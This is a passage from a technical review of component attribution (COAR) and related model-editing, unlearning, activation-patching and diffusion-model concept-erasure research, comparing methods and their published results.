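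Shah and colleagues cite this result and count their own edits as evidence for the opposite view, that locating a behaviour can help in editing it. The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different models (image classifiers and a language model) and different units (filters and much larger layers). The more basic reason is that a COAR score estimates how the output changes when a component is ablated, and COAR-EDIT then ablates it, so the measurement and the edit use the same operation. Causal tracing measures where information passes through the model, while ROME writes new information into it. Hase and colleagues drew this distinction themselves, concluding that tracing and editing address different questions.

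How much the choice of location matters also depends on the kind of edit. ROME computes an update to an entire weight matrix, so it can compensate for a poor location. In an ablation, only the choice of components can be adjusted, so a bad choice makes the edit fail.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that varied the power of the edit while keeping the model and the locations fixed. From the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B, the researchers chose the 16 whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, made the model's answers more truthful when applied to these heads, but often had no noticeable effect when applied to 16 random ones. The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit at each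 location. With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both sets gave results nearly as good as retraining all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five were each enough to achieve similar results.

Location thus mattered for the crude edit but not for the optimised one. COAR-EDIT is one of the crude edits, which is why good scores can help it. Wang and Veitch also concluded that if an edit works equally well in many places, its success at one of them is no evidence that the behaviour resides there. This counts against a stronger reading of the COAR results, in which the CIFAR-10 experiment is "localizing" the backdoor, as the preprint by Shah and colleagues describes it. That reading has some support, because ablation is much less flexible than a trained edit, and images that highlight what the 25 filters respond to point to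 the blue square. But nobody checked whether a different 25 filters would have worked as well. The result therefore shows that ablating these filters is enough to disable the trigger, though other sets might also work.

Later work on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a language model, gives more reason to care about where an edit is made. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits confined to components that different methods had located. Edits to the components that look up facts held up better when the question came in another format, and better resisted attempts to teach the model the facts again. Edits based on other ways of locating the facts did markedly worse. The benefit of choosing the right location may therefore not show up in an edit's immediate success, which is what Hase and colleagues measured.

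In all such studies, nobody knows where the model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. The researchers trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own 5% of the weights, picked at random from a pool containing most of the model's weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. Given the true locations, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

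This is the clearest evidence so far that knowing the location helps, although the models stored the details in separate places only because the training forced them to. It also suggests a further test of the chain-link fence edit, which lowered accuracy on that class. Shah and colleagues did not report whether a little retraining would restore the accuracy. Component ablation would work poorly in the LACUNA models because the chosen weights are scattered at random. A typical row of a weight matrix contains some from every group, so zeroing the row would damage all the groups.

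However good the scores, overlap between a model's abilities also limits what an edit can do. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia so that their representations of biology and of other subjects overlapped to different degrees, then used three unlearning methods to remove biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the models with the least under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training could have changed other properties of the models too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

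In the conference version of the COAR paper, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the value of locating a behaviour depends partly on how difficult the edit is. Their pen edit fits this, since its largest side effects were on pictures of similar objects, which probably depend on some of the same filters.

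## How does COAR compare with other ways of studying a model's internals?

COAR-EDIT found three filters whose ablation corrects the model's prediction for the photograph of the pen, without needing to know what those filters detect. Much other research on neural networks tries to find out what a model's parts detect, or to trace the steps by which a model performs a task.

### Circuits, probes and feature visualization

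Circuit researchers start from a behaviour that a person has described and look for the parts and connections that produce it. In a well-known example from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found attention heads that detect the repeated name, others that make the model less likely to choose it, and others that copy the remaining name to the output.

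COAR would give every head a score for its effect on the margin of "Mary" in this one sentence. The scores wouldn't show that one head feeds another, or that the same heads do the same job in other sentences. But they would predict the effect of ablating any combination of heads, including heads outside the circuit. COAR also needs no description of the behaviour in advance, which helps with an error like misclassifying a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, where nobody has a theory of what went wrong.

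Two other methods describe what a part represents. Probing trains a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the layer carries that information, although the model may never use it. Feature visualization searches for the images that make a filter respond most strongly, and has revealed filters that detect curves and whole objects. Neither method predicts how the pen's margin would change without a given filter. A curve detector can have a score near zero on that photograph, and a filter with a high score may not correspond to any feature a person can name.

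### Which images give a filter its highest scores?

In one analysis, Shah and colleagues looked at what individual filters represent. They picked filters at random from the ResNet-50 and displayed the images on which each filter had its highest scores. Of the six filters shown, they describe three as having an obvious theme: purple flowers, watch faces and glass-shaped objects. Two others had a mix of dissimilar images.

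They connect the mixtures with superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For instance, two neurons can represent three features as three directions in a plane, if the features rarely occur together. Each neuron then responds to more than one feature. If a filter works like this, ablating it to change predictions on one kind of image will also affect unrelated kinds, which is a problem for any edit that can only switch off whole filters.

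Superposition is only one possible reason for the mixtures. The images may share something that people overlook, or the scores may be noisy, since the regression had only 4.4 runs per filter. The clear cases can also be misread. If a filter has high scores on watch faces, those predictions depend on it, but it might be responding to a round outline or to small printed marks.

One way to deal with superposition is to learn the units of analysis instead of taking them from the architecture. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. In principle, COAR could score any learned unit that an analyst can switch off, but Shah and colleagues used only filters, neurons and rows of weights.

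The COAR paper also uses each image's full list of scores as coordinates to find its nearest neighbours. In a network fine-tuned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, neighbouring faces shared hair colour, backgrounds and accessories, and in one case showed the same person in different poses. This suggests that the scores reflect how the network processes an image as well as its final prediction. However, ordinary activations also tend to place similar images close together, and the paper doesn't compare the two.

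### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a part of a language model matters. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a sentence and a corrupted version of it, and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. If copying the original activation into the corrupted run restores the original answer, the component carries information needed for that answer. Hase and colleagues used a version of this method, called causal tracing, in the Space Needle example.

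Each component needs its own run, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe the calculation: two forward passes record the activations on both inputs, and one backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient for every activation at once. The estimated effect of restoring component $k$ is then

$$\gamma_k \approx \left(a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

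If a neuron's value is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.8, the estimate is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2.

Shah and colleagues say their leave-one-out baseline is similar to activation patching, and that gradient-times-parameter is similar to attribution patching. But they note that, unlike patching, their ablations change weights instead of activations, and that they track a different output.

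Zeroing a head's weights removes its output at every position in a text, while activation patching can replace that output at a single word. Patching also inserts a value that the component produces on some other input. COAR's lead over leave-one-out therefore doesn't show that it would beat activation patching as circuit researchers practise it.

Some researchers use "attribution" for a quantity that involves no intervention. *reward-lens* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The final score is a weighted sum of what every layer has added to the model's running total, so each layer's direct share is its term in that sum. These shares predicted patching results poorly. Late layers with the largest shares had almost no effect when patched, while some early layers with unremarkable shares had large effects. For one model's scoring of correctness,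 the rank correlation between direct shares and patching effects across 64 components was 0.125. COAR avoids this particular gap because it estimates its scores from interventions.

The usual test of a ranking is also weaker than COAR's, which requires predicting the size of the change from ablating an arbitrary set of components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ablates or restores the top-ranked ones and measures the model's confidence. Its listed baselines include attribution patching but not COAR. On one dataset, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored a total of 92.8, compared with 7.8 for a random ranking. A test on which such a crude method scores nearly perfectly can't distinguish well between good methods.

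### Does it matter how the components are ablated?

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda (2023) found that patching can identify different components depending on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output. This makes it harder to say where a behaviour is located. In the conference version of their paper, Shah and colleagues reply that COAR is "agnostic to the choice of ablation method".

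COAR's procedure will run with any ablation, but the scores depend on which one is chosen. Suppose again that a filter has the same large output on every image, say 10, and that the margin falls by 0.3 for each unit by which that output drops. Zeroing the filter lowers the margin by 3, and halving it lowers the margin by 1.5. Replacing its output with the average over other images leaves the margin unchanged, so the filter would look important under the first two ablations and irrelevant under the third.

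Shah and colleagues tested only zeroing and halving, and found that the two gave very similar scores. Because both change a component in the same direction, this is little evidence about other kinds of ablation, such as replacing the component's output with its average. The paper mentions ablations designed to keep activations within their normal range, but reports no results for them.

Someone who plans to edit the model by zeroing some filters should compute the scores by zeroing too, and then this objection matters little. It still applies if the goal is to learn what the intact network relies on.

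### CAD: from filters to single weights

The most substantial extension of component attribution is to image generators. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) applied the linear form to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it over many steps. Unlike COAR, their method, CAD (component attribution for diffusion models), treats each weight as a component. It also explains how well the model generates a concept, such as "English Springer" (a breed of dog), instead of explaining one prediction.

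Nguyen and colleagues judged COAR's sampling too expensive for this. The model has hundreds of millions of weights, so even one ablated run per weight is out of reach, and generating a picture takes many passes through the network. They use a first-order estimate instead. If $J$ measures how strongly the model expresses the concept, the score of weight $w_i$ is

$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

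A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.2, so setting it to zero should lower $J$ by about 0.2. This scoring method is the gradient-times-parameter baseline from the COAR paper, with the sign chosen so that helpful weights score positive. Scoring and editing took about 66 seconds per object.

To erase an object, they define $J$ as the squared difference between the noise the model predicts given the object's name and the noise it predicts given an empty prompt. If ablation brings this difference close to zero, the name no longer influences the picture. They zeroed the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights in the network's feed-forward layers, generated 500 pictures per class and had a ResNet-50 classify them. The share of English Springer pictures classified correctly fell from 93.8% to 1.4%, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%.

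Unlike the COAR experiments, these come with rival editing methods tested on the same task. The table averages the published results over all ten classes:

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD-Erase | zeroes single weights | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune | removes neurons | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | retrains the network | 0.7% | 51.2% |
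| UCE | rewrites layers that read the prompt | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | continues from UCE's result | 0.1% | 77.8% |

CAD-Erase clearly beats the other removal-based method, but RECE erases more and does almost no damage to other classes. Nguyen and colleagues call their results on par with RECE and UCE, which overstates how well CAD-Erase preserves the other classes. However, UCE fails on some objects, leaving 15.2% of churches recognisable, compared with 1.6% for CAD-Erase.

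Ablating weights with negative scores has the opposite effect. For this, Nguyen and colleagues scored the weights with a different $J$, based on how well the model reconstructs five real photographs of the object. The share of recognisable churches rose from 76.2% to 93.8%, and that of cassette players, which the model draws badly, rose from 7.2% to 27.6%. COAR had already assigned negative scores to components in image classifiers, so the negative components that Nguyen and colleagues present as a discovery may be new only for diffusion models.

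### Why does a poor predictor make a good editor?

CAD's success is surprising at first, because gradient-times-parameter did badly in the COAR paper. When 5% of the ResNet-50's filters were ablated, the gradient-times-parameter forecasts had a correlation of only 0.17 with the true margins.

The two settings differ in how much the ablation changes the network. A first-order estimate is accurate for small changes. Zeroing a filter removes all of its weights, and a 5% ablation zeroes more than a thousand filters at once. CAD caps the share of weights it removes from each row of a matrix, so most neurons keep nearly all of their weights. The COAR results are consistent with this, since the baseline's correlation on the ResNet-50 rose from 0.04 to 0.17 as the ablated share fell from 10% to 5%.

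Nguyen and colleagues also checked the estimate directly by ablating small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and found a good correlation between predicted and actual changes in $J$. This check doesn't cover the edits, which remove the weights with the highest scores. Those weights tend to be large or sensitive, and a first-order estimate is least reliable for them. The edits do show that the ranking is good enough to find useful weights, even if the predicted changes in $J$ are off.

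It is unclear whether COAR's extra accuracy improves its edits. In a diffusion model, at least, a score that takes far less compute can identify weights well enough to remove an object. Neither paper tests both kinds of score on the same edit, which would answer the question more directly.

Nguyen and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that knowledge of a concept is stored in a small number of weights. An experiment in their own appendix gives reason to doubt this. Doubling the weights with negative scores cut average accuracy on the erased class to 3.5% and left accuracy on the other classes at 70.6%, almost the same result as zeroing the weights with positive scores. Since changing either set of weights can erase an object, Wang and Veitch's objection to inferring a location from a successful edit applies here too. The model also responded unevenly to scaling, as multiplying the negatively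 scored weights by 1.5 had practically no effect, while multiplying them by 3 cut accuracy on the other classes to 35.8%.

The choice of layers also mattered. Ablation in the layers that connect the picture to the prompt left 25.4% of the target pictures recognisable and reduced accuracy on the other classes to 42.3%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the same weights are used for many concepts.

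### One set of techniques for three kinds of attribution

COAR estimates its scores by regression and CAD by gradients, but both aim at the same linear function. Zhang and colleagues, in their position paper, find this pattern across the whole of attribution research. Whether the scores belong to input features, training examples or model components, researchers obtain them with the same three techniques:

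| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the effect | grey out part of an image | retrain without one example | activation patching |
| Use gradients | gradient for each pixel | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Fit a linear function | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

The three rows overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that LIME also changes the input, and COAR likewise has to ablate components before it can fit its regression. They acknowledge that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't belong in any of the rows.

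Shapley values, which come from game theory, exist for all three fields. A component's Shapley value is its average effect when the components are added in random order. In the toy model with output $2\max(a,b)+c$, component $a$ adds 2 if it comes before $b$ and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 1. COAR gives $a$ only about 0.1 when each component has a 5% chance of ablation, because $b$ is then nearly always present. Neither score is correct in general. Shapley values average over component sets of every size, including networks with almost every component missing, while COAR stays near the intact network.

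Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers studying components rarely use second derivatives, which describe how two things act together, although researchers studying input features and training data do. They note that COAR leaves out such interactions between components.

### Interactions between components

A linear function gives each component a fixed effect, whatever else is missing. The simplest way to measure a departure from linearity is to compare four cases. In the toy model, with $c$ removed, the output is 2 with both $a$ and $b$, 2 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Their interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, whereas for any linear function the same sum is zero. The negative sign means that the two components substitute for each other.

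Mammeri and Gagné (2025), in *High-Order Component Attribution via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, extend COAR to capture interactions between components. They keep its ablation data but replace the linear function with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a small network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They then approximate the fitted network with a formula and differentiate it with respect to several components at once, which gives an interaction score for the group. In preliminary tests on standard image classifiers, this predicted the effects of ablation more accurately than the linear version. Of the later work discussed here, it is the most direct test of COAR's central assumption that a linear function can approximate these effects.

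Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, cite COAR and take up the same idea, but they perturb a model's inputs instead of its parts. The inputs are the particles in a jet, a spray of debris from a collision, and there are at most 32 of them. Their surrogate has 144 adjustable numbers per input, so size is an obstacle to using it on a model's parts. A surrogate of that shape for the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters would have about 3.3 million adjustable numbers, while COAR fitted 22,721 to 100,000 runs.

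Another approach assumes that few interactions matter and searches only for those. *SPEX* (2025) does this for input features, using methods for decoding noisy signals. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and it reconstructs a language model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) applies the search to attention heads. The experiment selects which heads to keep when pruning a group of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about American history. The model stayed more accurate when the selection accounted for interactions than when it used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. The comparison doesn't include COAR, but LASSO is closely related to it. The heads to remove are also picked deliberately, a case that COAR's random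 ablations don't cover. The experiment tests only one subject and a small part of one model, so it doesn't show how much worse a linear score would do elsewhere.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses "interaction" to mean something closer to a circuit's connections. Its scores estimate how strongly one component's output influences later attention heads or feed-forward blocks. The paper tests them by subtracting a component's output from what one type of later block receives, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Within a layer, the scores had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.96 with this drop in performance, in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores describe routes through the model, which COAR omits, but the test removes one component's output at a time, so it doesn't show whether they can predict the effect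 of ablating many components together.
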